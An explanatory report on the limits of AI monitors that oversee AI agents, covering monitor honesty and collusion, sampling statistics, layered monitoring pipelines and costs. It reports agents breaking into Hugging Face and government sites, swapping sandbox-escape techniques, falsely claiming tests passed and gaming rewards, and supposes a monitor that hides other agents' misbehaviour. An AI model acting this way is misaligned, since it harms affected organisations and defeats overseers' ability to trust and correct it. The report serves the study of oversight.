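# The limits of evaluating and monitoring AI agents with other AI agents

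## What it means for AI agents to monitor AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a terminal (where programmers type commands) or other agents. Businesses now run more agents than their staff can watch, so they use monitors, which are models or agents that read another agent's activity and judge whether it is acceptable. The leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to read other models' reasoning and to spot attempted misuse before coding agents became popular in late 2025, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, in the AI publication Transformer. Anthropic has also built agents that try to design and run tests of other models' alignment, meaning how closely a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it.

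### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that describes the project. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows roughly this case through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The programmer types one sentence, and a program around the model, called the harness, places it at the end of a long prompt. Before the request come instructions written for that particular model, definitions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The permissions message describes a sandbox, a restricted environment for running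 commands, but the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it writes some brief reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the user, such as "I added a diagram".

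The transcript of a run contains its instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. The reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers is called its chain of thought. Monitors read it where they can, because a command that deletes a file looks the same whatever the reason for it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But monitors can't always read the full chain of thought. In the Codex run, each piece of reasoning comes as a readable summary plus a block of encrypted text that OpenAI decrypts on its own servers, so a monitor working from the user's copy can read only the summary of the reasoning.

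In long runs, the prompt can also grow too long for the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is again encrypted, and the agent continues from that list. Anyone who reads the prompt after that sees a condensed version of what came before.

The agent may also delegate parts of the job. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how this works in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main agent writes a message describing a subtask, and a subagent normally works from that message without seeing the earlier conversation, then sends back a summary. Subagents can start further subagents, down to five levels, and each writes a separate transcript file, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. A request for one diagram can therefore produce several transcripts, with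 the main one containing reports of the subagents' work. If a third-level subagent ran the tests, saw two fail and wrote "tests pass", the main transcript may include that claim but no record of the failures.

Some of the information a monitor needs is not in the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent might finish with "Your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database contains no reservation. A monitor that reads only the transcript could not check that claim.

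*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes oversight of an agent as a chain from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning, then to its actions, and finally to the monitor. Each link has its own limits. The written reasoning may omit what drove the computation, and the monitor may misread faithful reasoning.

### Monitoring, evaluation and investigation

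People want AI to check AI for different purposes, and mistakes have different consequences in each. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in training or use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Auditing relies largely on testing models under set conditions, which is more broadly called evaluation.

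Monitoring means watching live or recent work. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) say its purpose is to observe agents, detect failures and intervene before things go wrong, though they doubt that mature infrastructure for this exists at the volumes now in use. A monitor raises a flag to report that a transcript or action needs attention. If it fails to raise one, the action goes ahead, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible. The damage can also spread beyond the run. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, coding agents inside AI companies reach into production infrastructure and potentially into the systems that train and evaluate future models, so one missed edit could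 affect those models. A needless flag does less harm, but somebody has to look at it while the agent waits, and an operator who gets too many either loses the benefit of the agent's autonomy or stops reading them.

In an evaluation, the evaluators give an agent a task in a controlled environment, and a grader scores the result. The grader is a program or model that decides whether the agent passed. People can also grade, but they are slower and more expensive. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, because it is fast and reproducible, and with models where the task is too open-ended for fixed checks. Wrongly passing a model is arguably worse than not testing it, because the developer then releases a faulty model with evidence in its favour. Graders also fail agents wrongly. In a flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy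 that got the customer a better result than the expected answer, and the grader marked it as a failure. Running the test more times makes the score more precise but doesn't correct such errors, because the same faulty rule scores every run.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that evaluation cannot make monitoring unnecessary, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions such a system might take. Thorough testing of multi-step behaviour also costs more than most deployers can afford. A person or another AI system therefore has to judge the agent's work while it is going on.

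To help investigate an incident, an analysis agent reads many transcripts after the fact and reports what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised agent activity and began reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). If an investigation's findings are wrong, engineers repair the wrong thing, and an organisation that needed a warning may never get one. The findings may also come to matter in court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging among other things that it tested highly capable models without adequate monitoring.

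Ground truth is the correct verdict on a case, established independently of the monitor under test. Evaluators can create it by planting misbehaviour in a transcript and recording where they put it. Live monitors and investigators of real incidents don't have it, because the correct verdict is what they are trying to find, though investigators have more time to look.

### Competence and honesty

A monitor can fail because it does not detect a problem, or because it detects the problem and does not report it. The first is a failure of competence and the second is a failure of honesty, which here means only that the monitor's report matches what it detected. Both failures can produce the same report of no problems, but improving the monitor's ability to detect problems helps only with the first. A monitor can be dishonest without planning to deceive anyone. If training happened to reward short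 reports that raised few problems, a model might learn to leave some findings out.

An invented example shows why the difference complicates testing. Two monitors, A and B, each review the same 1,000 transcripts with known ground truth, 100 of which contain planted misbehaviour. Each monitor flags 95 of the 100 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 good ones. Both therefore have the same scores on three measures. Recall, the share of real misbehaviour that a monitor flags, is 95%. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable activity that a monitor wrongly flags, is 1%. Precision, the share of flags that point to real misbehaviour, is 95 out of 104, or about 91%.

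Suppose two equally capable monitors, A and B, get identical scores on a test that uses planted transcripts, and both are then deployed. Monitor A performs as it did in the test. Monitor B behaves differently when transcripts lack the staged look of the planted ones. It never flags agents that run on the same model as itself, so its recall on those agents is zero. Nobody could have predicted from the test scores which monitor would fail this way.

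The same point in terms of probability: the odds that a monitor is honest, after seeing its score, equal the odds before the test multiplied by

P(score | honest) / P(score | dishonest).

If a dishonest monitor would score just as well as an honest one, this ratio is 1. Even a score of 100% should then not change a person's belief about the monitor's honesty, although they have learned quite a lot about its competence.

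The example assumes that B can tell a test from real work. If it cannot, its omissions during the test will count as missed cases and lower its score. The test then does bear on honesty, although a low score alone would not show whether B failed to notice problems or chose not to report them. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists frontier models' increasing ability to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour among the pressures already visible. That concerns models under evaluation in general, and a model reading another agent's transcript may have fewer clues that it is being tested. Still, it would be rash to assume that monitors lack this ability.

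Even monitor A will look worse in use than it did in the test, because misbehaviour is rarer in live work. The base rate, which is how common misbehaviour is in the activity being monitored, was one in ten in the test. Suppose it is one in a thousand in live work. Among a million transcripts, A then raises 950 correct flags and 9,990 mistaken ones, so its precision drops below 9% even though the monitor hasn't changed. Neither a large number of false alarms nor a good test score is therefore good evidence of whether a monitor is honest.

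Honesty of this kind is one part of alignment. When it fails in the agent's favour, as with B, the result may be collusion, in which a monitor and the agent it monitors act together against the people who rely on the monitor. They can collude without exchanging messages, since two copies of one model with the same unwanted tendency could independently stay silent about the same things.

### The argument in premises

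The worry about AI agents monitoring AI agents can be summarized as a short argument, in which the third and fifth steps follow from the steps before them.

1. People cannot read the records that agents produce, or cannot read enough of them in time to matter.
2. Simple software, such as keyword searches and fixed rules, cannot judge whether the conduct in those records was acceptable.
3. So capable AI models must do most of the reading and judging.
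4. A capable model may share the faults it is there to find.
5. So the trustworthiness of the oversight depends on the alignment already achieved in the models that carry it out.

Premise 1 is mostly a matter of measurement, since one can count how much text agents produce and how much a person reads in an hour. *Regulating AI Agents* stresses how hard real-time supervision becomes when agents and their subagents interact at superhuman speed. Deciding how much reading is "enough" takes some judgement, because a sample might be enough for misbehaviour that is common and mild but would not be for misbehaviour that is rare and catastrophic.

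Premise 2 can also be tested by running the rules over transcripts with known ground truth and counting the errors. Claude Code gives an idea of the likely result. It scans every subagent's final report and adds a warning line when the text imitates the harness's own messages or mentions certain permission settings, but Anthropic's documentation says the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious. Fixed rules match patterns, whereas judging whether "delete the old backups" was a sensible step requires knowing what the user asked for and what else was on the disk. However, a simple database query can establish whether the flight reservation exists, and does so better than any language model reading the agent's account. The premise is about judging conduct and is much weaker when applied to checking outcomes.

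Step 3 follows only if people have chosen to run agents at this scale and to have the records judged. They could instead run fewer agents or leave most of the records unread. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with government decisions, argues that the realistic alternative to AI review is often no review, and that an AI overseer could in theory process every case where people now manage only a sample. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that agents leave logs and reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that agents can feasibly be monitored continuously, which people would not tolerate for themselves. These are good reasons to use AI monitors, even mediocre ones. But a complete record helps only if whatever reads it is reliable, and these arguments don't establish how far to trust a monitor that reports nothing wrong.

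Premise 4 has to be split into a question of competence and a question of honesty. On competence, a monitor may share an agent's blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that common weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. The paper is about AI that does safety research, but the same mechanism plausibly applies to monitoring. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 2% of its runs and a monitor misses 5% of misbehaviour. If the monitor's misses don't depend on the kind of mistake the agent makes, one run in a thousand is both bad and unflagged. If the agent's mistakes all come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, the rate could be as high as one run in fifty. Researchers can test for shared blind spots by checking whether monitors miss the errors of related models more often than those of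 unrelated ones.

A monitor may also share an agent's unwanted tendencies, and measuring this raises the same problem as with monitor B. Tests are informative only to the extent that the monitor cannot recognise them. Beyond that, evaluators have to judge how likely such a tendency is from what is known about how developers trained the model. Some of the evidence is in the developers' internal systems, where their staff can examine it, as can outside evaluators who are given employee-like access for a review called an embedded assessment.

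Step 5 is also a judgement, and the most important one. It matters especially for scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise systems they could not supervise unaided. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a race in which people need AI assistance to keep pace, but keep that assistance only as long as they can catch and fix any tendency in it to be uncooperative. If they fall behind, they lose the tools they were using to keep up. EleutherAI expects advanced AI to be better at building monitors, but treats whether it will actually help build them as a separate question, which it calls complex and path dependent.

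Monitoring can work even if it depends on the monitor's alignment. The models now in use may be honest enough to check their successors, in which case the dependence does no harm. It also matters less when other safeguards are in place. If an agent has no permission to delete backups, and neither it nor its monitor can change that, a monitor that doesn't report an attempted deletion does much less harm.

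## Why people cannot read the records themselves

The best public data on how far agents' records exceed what people can read comes from OpenAI, which spent the autumn of 2026 searching its own records for things its agents had done without permission.

### OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity

The search followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The models may well have done the same elsewhere, less visibly, so the company had reason to search old training and testing runs.

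On 30 September OpenAI estimated that it had about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, of records to review. Zahn describes the method most fully in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. After a broad search, AI reviewers narrow down the results in three passes, and human investigators look at each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, or roughly $3 per processor per hour. OpenAI expects the review to take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Six months at that rate would cost over $90 million.

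OpenAI also estimated how long a person would need. If the data were all plain English, one reader going at 240 words a minute without sleep would finish in about 66 million years, a figure that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) relays from the Guardian. The sum is easy to redo. An English word takes up about six bytes, counting the space after it, so:

50 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 6 bytes a word ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁵ words

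8.3 × 10¹⁵ words ÷ 240 words a minute ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³ minutes ≈ 66 million years

The arithmetic is right, but the "if" matters. Agents' records contain program code, web pages and the output of commands, and perhaps images, which take up a lot of space for what a person would need to read in them. Repetition may inflate the total too. If OpenAI stores in full the growing prompt that a harness sends at each step, a run of 200 equal steps takes up about 100 times as much space as one copy of its text. (Compression would work the other way, since compressed files hold more text than their size suggests.)

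The 66 million years could therefore be too high by a factor of a thousand, but even then there would be too much for people to read. Someone who reads for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, is nearly five times slower than OpenAI's hypothetical reader, who never sleeps, so reading everything in one year would take about 314 million people, or 314,000 if the estimate is a thousand times too high. Even if only one byte in 100,000 needed reading, by the original estimate more than 3,000 people would have to read full time for a year, and something would first have to find those bytes for them.

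Money does little to change this. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, $500,000 a day pays for about 2,000 readers, who would need some 95,000 years to read 50 petabytes of plain text. Judging what the records contain is expensive; storing them is not the obstacle. OpenAI's internal data platform already held 600 petabytes by early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*.

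Reading all the records takes a lot of computing for AI models too. To finish in six months, each of the 7,000 processors would have to process the equivalent of about 75,000 words every second. That is probably too fast for a large model to read everything carefully, so the broad search presumably discards most of the data before any capable model reads it. People then see only what is left after several rounds of filtering by software.

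The Australian cases give an idea of how long this takes. OpenAI's models accessed several Australian government sites without authorisation in June. The company found the activity in mid-August and told the agencies between 10 and 24 September, according to Zahn. Only on 29 September did it discover another case, in which agents had reached non-public historical data on bushfires through a New South Wales government site. It reviewed the case for 48 hours before informing the state, so the site's owners did not know for about three months that they had a weakness to fix. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian attributed the delay between these disclosures to the volume of data.

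One month into the review, OpenAI had found no second compromise on the scale of Hugging Face, though it expected to find more cases. The more likely the search was to find a compromise that large, the more reassuring this result is, but outsiders are poorly placed to judge that likelihood. California's lawsuit against the company alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and made only 27 public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a November report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. Even a court that ordered OpenAI to hand over the records would have the same 50 petabytes to go through.

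### New records arrive faster than people read

While people review a backlog of records, the agents keep working. AI companies now run tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises at the same time, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that draws on reporting by Fortune. In these exercises, a model attempts tasks in simulated environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Other AI models do much of the setup and monitoring, so staff can see scores rise without seeing which unwanted behaviours the model is learning.

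People read too slowly to keep up with thousands of agents. For a rough estimate, suppose 10,000 agents each add only ten words a second to their transcripts, including the results of tool calls. Together they produce 100,000 words a second. A person reading 240 words a minute reads four words a second, so keeping up would require 25,000 people reading around the clock, plus others to relieve them. Doubling the number of agents would double the number of readers needed.

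Some of those words will be trivial, but even a reader who knows the system could skip the wrong ones, because an agent doing something it should not may bury the important line in a long, boring output.

### Approving each action

Agents could instead ask before they act, so that a person judges each step as it happens. Coding agents already do this for some commands. But if an agent takes 300 steps and a person thinks for 30 seconds about each, the reviewing takes two and a half hours, and for many jobs that person might as well have done the work themselves. In large training runs, there is nobody to ask.

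People who have to keep approving an agent's actions tend to approve them faster. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, discusses this "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the prompts. To decide carefully, users would have to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what its next action could lead to, while also doing their own work. Known biases make this harder. People often accept automated suggestions that are wrong, and they agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as they do with an approval prompt. Experience doesn't fully protect against this. The paper cites work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

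Even a careful approver sees one step at a time, and some misconduct only becomes visible across several steps. It is often routine for an agent to read a settings file that contains a password, or to connect to an outside server, but not to connect to the server in order to send it the password. One task behind the Australian incidents was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. Someone asked to approve a visit to an official statistics site for that purpose would have had good reason to approve it.

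Another, older worry is that supervising a machine makes people worse at supervising it, which Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose skill and lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think the same is happening with AI agents. They say developers grow distant from the code they have to review, and people who learn a task with an agent's help from the beginning may never gain the expertise to notice its mistakes. They add that training could reinforce poor oversight, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. If that feedback includes careless approvals, the next model learns that people are happy with actions they barely looked at.

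The evidence for this loss of skill among people who supervise agents is still fairly limited. It comes from earlier kinds of automation, studies of people writing essays with chatbots, and users' own reports. The volume of records is a problem regardless, because even an expert who never tired would not have time to read them all.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend ways to improve human oversight rather than giving up on it. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and interfaces that help people regain their understanding of what an agent is doing, and they want employers to rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. These measures could plausibly make someone much better at supervising three agents, but would not help that person supervise three thousand. The pauses would also reduce the number of agents anyone can handle.

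Legal rules that require a person to be in charge face the same problem, because they don't give that person more time to oversee the system. The European Union's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to watch for anomalies, resist automation bias and override the system. *Regulating AI Agents* finds this approach poorly suited to systems designed to run largely without people.

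Fatigue limits human review even when software selects the cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October, reports that false alarms prevent the company from running alerts around the clock for all of its work. Only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can wake somebody at any hour. Other traffic raises alerts during office hours, except for internal use of Codex, for which OpenAI has switched alerts off.

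### Reading a random sample

Perhaps people can carefully read a random sample of agents' records and leave the rest unread, just as a cannery checks quality without opening every tin.

Reading a random sample of transcripts works well for common faults. Suppose that 5% of an agent's transcripts contain some fault, such as a claim that the agent ran tests when it did not. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 transcripts with the fault, and the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is roughly between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is precise enough for most decisions about whether to fix the agent. The reading is also feasible, since one person could read 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 words each in about four months.

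A random sample of transcripts can easily miss a rare fault. If a share *p* of transcripts contains the fault, a random sample of *n* transcripts will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts, a sample of 1,000 will miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

| How common the fault is | Chance that 1,000 transcripts contain no example | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
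|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | about 300,000 |

Reading 30,000 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 11 years. Even if a sample of 1,000 transcripts contains no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 faulty transcripts in ten million.

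The table's figures also hold only if readers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, the chance of missing the 1-in-10,000 fault in a sample of 1,000 rises from 90% to 95%. However, finding one fault can lead readers to others. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to California's complaint, and anyone who came across one of their transcripts could have used it to find the rest. But if those 700 transcripts were among ten million, a sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of them.

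A developer can tolerate an agent that formats one file in 10,000 badly, but at the volumes large developers run, it could not tolerate one that broke into other people's computers at the same rate. For some purposes, knowing the rate is no use. OpenAI, for example, had to warn more than 100 particular organisations about particular intrusions. If each intrusion had left its trace in just one record, reading a random 1% of the records would have revealed about one of them, and OpenAI would have failed to warn nearly all of those organisations.

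### Reading only the risky part

People would find far more serious misbehaviour in the same reading time if they read the transcripts most likely to contain it. For example, if 1,000 of ten million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, a filter might select 100,000 transcripts that include 900 of the bad ones. People who read 1,000 of the selected transcripts at random should expect to find about nine bad ones, whereas 1,000 drawn at random from all ten million would probably include none.

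Simple rules can do part of the selecting. OpenAI's review looks for cases in which models accessed and changed websites or took actions involving passwords and other credentials, and software can pick out many such actions from network logs and permissions without judging what the agent was trying to do. But acceptable work often looks the same as misbehaviour. Government and university sites appear in OpenAI's cases partly because research agents tend to look for authoritative public sources, so a visit to a government site does not show whether an agent misbehaved. Finding out requires checking whether the agent went around a restriction, and sometimes whether the owner meant the data to be public. OpenAI cannot always tell, and in doubtful cases it notifies the organisation anyway.

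Rules also find only what the people who wrote them thought to look for. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that in September, researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had been using a German programming wiki to swap information and techniques for escaping sandboxes. A search for stolen passwords might not have found those pages. A search for every edit to a public website would have found them, but it would also have returned all the edits that agents had permission to make, and someone would again have to judge which edits were permitted.

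At this scale, an AI model has to judge most cases, and the people who read the transcripts it selects depend on it for everything they don't see. In the example above, the filter missed 100 bad transcripts among the 9.9 million it didn't select. If people check 1,000 of those at random, they have about a 1% chance of finding even one. Reading the selected transcripts would teach them a good deal about the filter's false alarms, but they would learn almost nothing about what it missed, even if every miss involved the same kind of misbehaviour or the same family of agents.

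OpenAI's monitoring system includes a check for this. According to Diario TI, its first stage uses cheap automated classifiers, and OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to the next stage, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the example, this would send on another 495,000 transcripts, containing about five of the 100 missed cases. This is a far better check than a human sample of 1,000, but reading that many transcripts would take one person almost 190 years, so another AI model reviews them.

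## How a layered monitoring system works

OpenAI and Anthropic use broadly similar designs to monitor AI agents. Software logs what the agents do. A cheap filter, such as OpenAI's classifiers, scans the log, and a stronger AI model reviews whatever the filter flags. A model then summarises the most worrying cases for a person, who decides whether to intervene. The stages run in this order because each costs more per transcript than the one before it, so it has to handle fewer of them.

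### From the log to the intervention

Later stages of monitoring can't judge what the log leaves out, but a complete log may cost more than a business can justify. Srikumar and Nguyen take the case of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They think storing and processing every step would be too expensive to be practical, and even a bank willing to pay would find the records spread among companies that don't share them. Logs also have accidental gaps. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, estimate that about 10% of the agents' activity is missing from the transcripts (cited in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). This activity is missing because the isolated environments in which the agents worked reset or shut down early.

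The filter has to shrink the log quickly, with little analysis of its meaning. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts for cases in which its models had gained internet access and misused it. The first scan, for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses, kept 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about, but this is only weak evidence that it catches most cases, since a search that catches 80% of real cases would find all four about 41% of the time. Web addresses are also unusually easy to search for. A false claim that some tests passed has no comparable marker, so a filter for false claims has to take some account of meaning.

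The stronger monitor reads fewer transcripts and gets more context for each. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes monitors that examine an agent's reasoning where it is available, its tool actions, and whole sequences of activity. They look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. Reading whole sequences helps detect misconduct whose individual steps look routine. Anthropic runs one monitor that reads only what the agent wrote and another that also reads the prompt. Only the second can be used to check whether a user asked for a deletion that the agent is about to carry out.

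The next step is a summary, which saves reviewers time. In August 2026, Anthropic's pipeline was sending about 50 runs a week to its researchers. If each transcript had 10,000 words, one person would need about 35 hours to read them all, but less than an hour to read 50 summaries of 200 words each. However, a summary can leave out the detail that made an action wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't open the transcript can't tell that it's missing.

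The person who reviews alerts at the end of the system can receive a correct alert and still make the wrong decision. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal software service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. The agents had done so on 26 June, the day before the first alert. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

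Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in checking the simulated environments in which the company trains its models. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Neither company has said how often its reviewers make such mistakes, but these cases show that a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

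The last stage is intervention. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the person on call can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule covers cases where people are unsure, so it probably would not have helped on 27 June, when the responders seem to have understood roughly what the agents were doing and thought it acceptable.

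Some interventions can undo damage as well as stop it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. Anthropic then resumed training from an earlier copy and changed the environments where the model had learned to cheat.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

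Some monitors judge an action before it runs. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, a second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. Anthropic built a narrower classifier for its cybersecurity tests after its models broke into other organisations' systems. When the classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Much of the monitoring of developers' own agents is instead "offline", meaning the monitor reviews actions after the agent has taken them.

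Blocking slows the agent. If each check takes two seconds, a run of 300 steps takes ten minutes longer. Checking only the calls that need elevated permissions avoids most of this delay, but leaves unmonitored any harm the agent can do with ordinary permissions.

False alarms also do more damage when they stop work. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable actions. If its errors are independent, it will interrupt 95% of acceptable 300-step runs at least once. To interrupt fewer than 5% of them, it would have to wrongly block no more than about one acceptable action in 6,000. An offline monitor with the same error rate wastes reviewers' time, but the agents keep working.

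A monitor that blocks actions must also work from less evidence, because it has only the run so far, whereas an offline monitor can process the whole run and compare it with others. Cybersecurity tests are especially hard to monitor live because both expected and unauthorised behaviour can involve hacking, as UK AISI explained after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The monitor needs information about which targets the evaluators have allowed, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors that information.

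The advantage of blocking is that it can prevent all of the harm from an action. As a rough formula:

share of harm prevented = recall × share of the harm still to come when somebody intervenes

For a blocking monitor, the second term is 1. For an offline monitor, it depends on how quickly the harm happens. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, a response one minute later is too late to prevent the loss. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits add up to an hour, so a response at that pace could have cut the exposure by about half if the monitor had noticed it immediately. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days, so an hour's delay would have mattered much less.

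Offline review can prevent more harm than blocking if it detects enough extra cases. Suppose a blocking monitor has a recall of 70% because it has little context, and an offline monitor has a recall of 90%. The offline monitor prevents more harm if at least 78% of the harm is still to come when people respond. This favours blocking for quick, irreversible actions and offline review for slow campaigns. A developer whose agents could do either needs both kinds of monitor.

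In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its auto-review system on runs from the Hugging Face attack and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That could well have been enough to stop the attack, since an attack with many steps might fail if a monitor blocks just some of them. But OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack it already understood, and the agents might have tried something else after the first block.

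If blocking an action during training lowers the model's reward, the model may learn to stop the behaviour that triggered the monitor, or it may learn to make that behaviour less visible. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring everything with a strong model costs a lot of computing. Suppose a strong monitor needs 25% as much computing as the agent it watches, and a cheap filter needs 0.5%. If the filter passes on 2% of the traffic, the two together cost:

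0.5% + 2% × 25% = 1%

The strong monitor alone would cost 25 times as much. The saving depends almost entirely on how little traffic the filter passes on. If it passed on 20%, the total cost would rise to 5.5%.

Anthropic achieved a reduction of about this size with its "constitutional classifiers", which check in real time whether a model's outputs violate its policies. Srikumar and Nguyen reported in July 2026 that the company had cut the classifiers' computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving more intensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. These figures don't transfer directly to agents. A monitor that checks an agent at every step may need everything that came before. If it rereads the whole history each time, the repetition adds up as it does in stored prompts, and over a 200-step run the monitor reads about 100 times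 the run's length. Reusing earlier computations or checking less often reduces the work.

Google DeepMind apparently expects monitoring to become more expensive. In June 2026 it published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, which write code and act on the company's systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". They would like businesses to spend their monitoring budgets according to risk, so that an agent checking loan applications gets much closer attention than one summarising meetings. They think that what businesses monitor currently depends on their engineering budgets.

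### Losses from one stage to the next

Every filter that saves money can also discard real misbehaviour. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases, and that the filter has a recall of 0.95, the stronger monitor 0.90, and the final stage, in which a person judges a summary, 0.85. If the misses at each stage are independent, the chain as a whole has a recall of:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

About 273 cases are never addressed, even though each stage seems to perform reasonably well when tested alone. The filter misses 50 of them, and the later stages discard the other 223 after the filter has caught them.

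Overall recall here could be as high as 85% if all the stages tend to miss the same cases, because the later stages would mostly miss cases that were already lost. It drops to 70% if they all miss different cases. The assumption of independence matters much more when two monitors read the same transcripts and either can raise the alarm. Monitors with recalls of 0.95 and 0.90 would together miss 0.5% of cases if their misses were independent, but 5% if the weaker monitor also missed everything that the stronger one missed.

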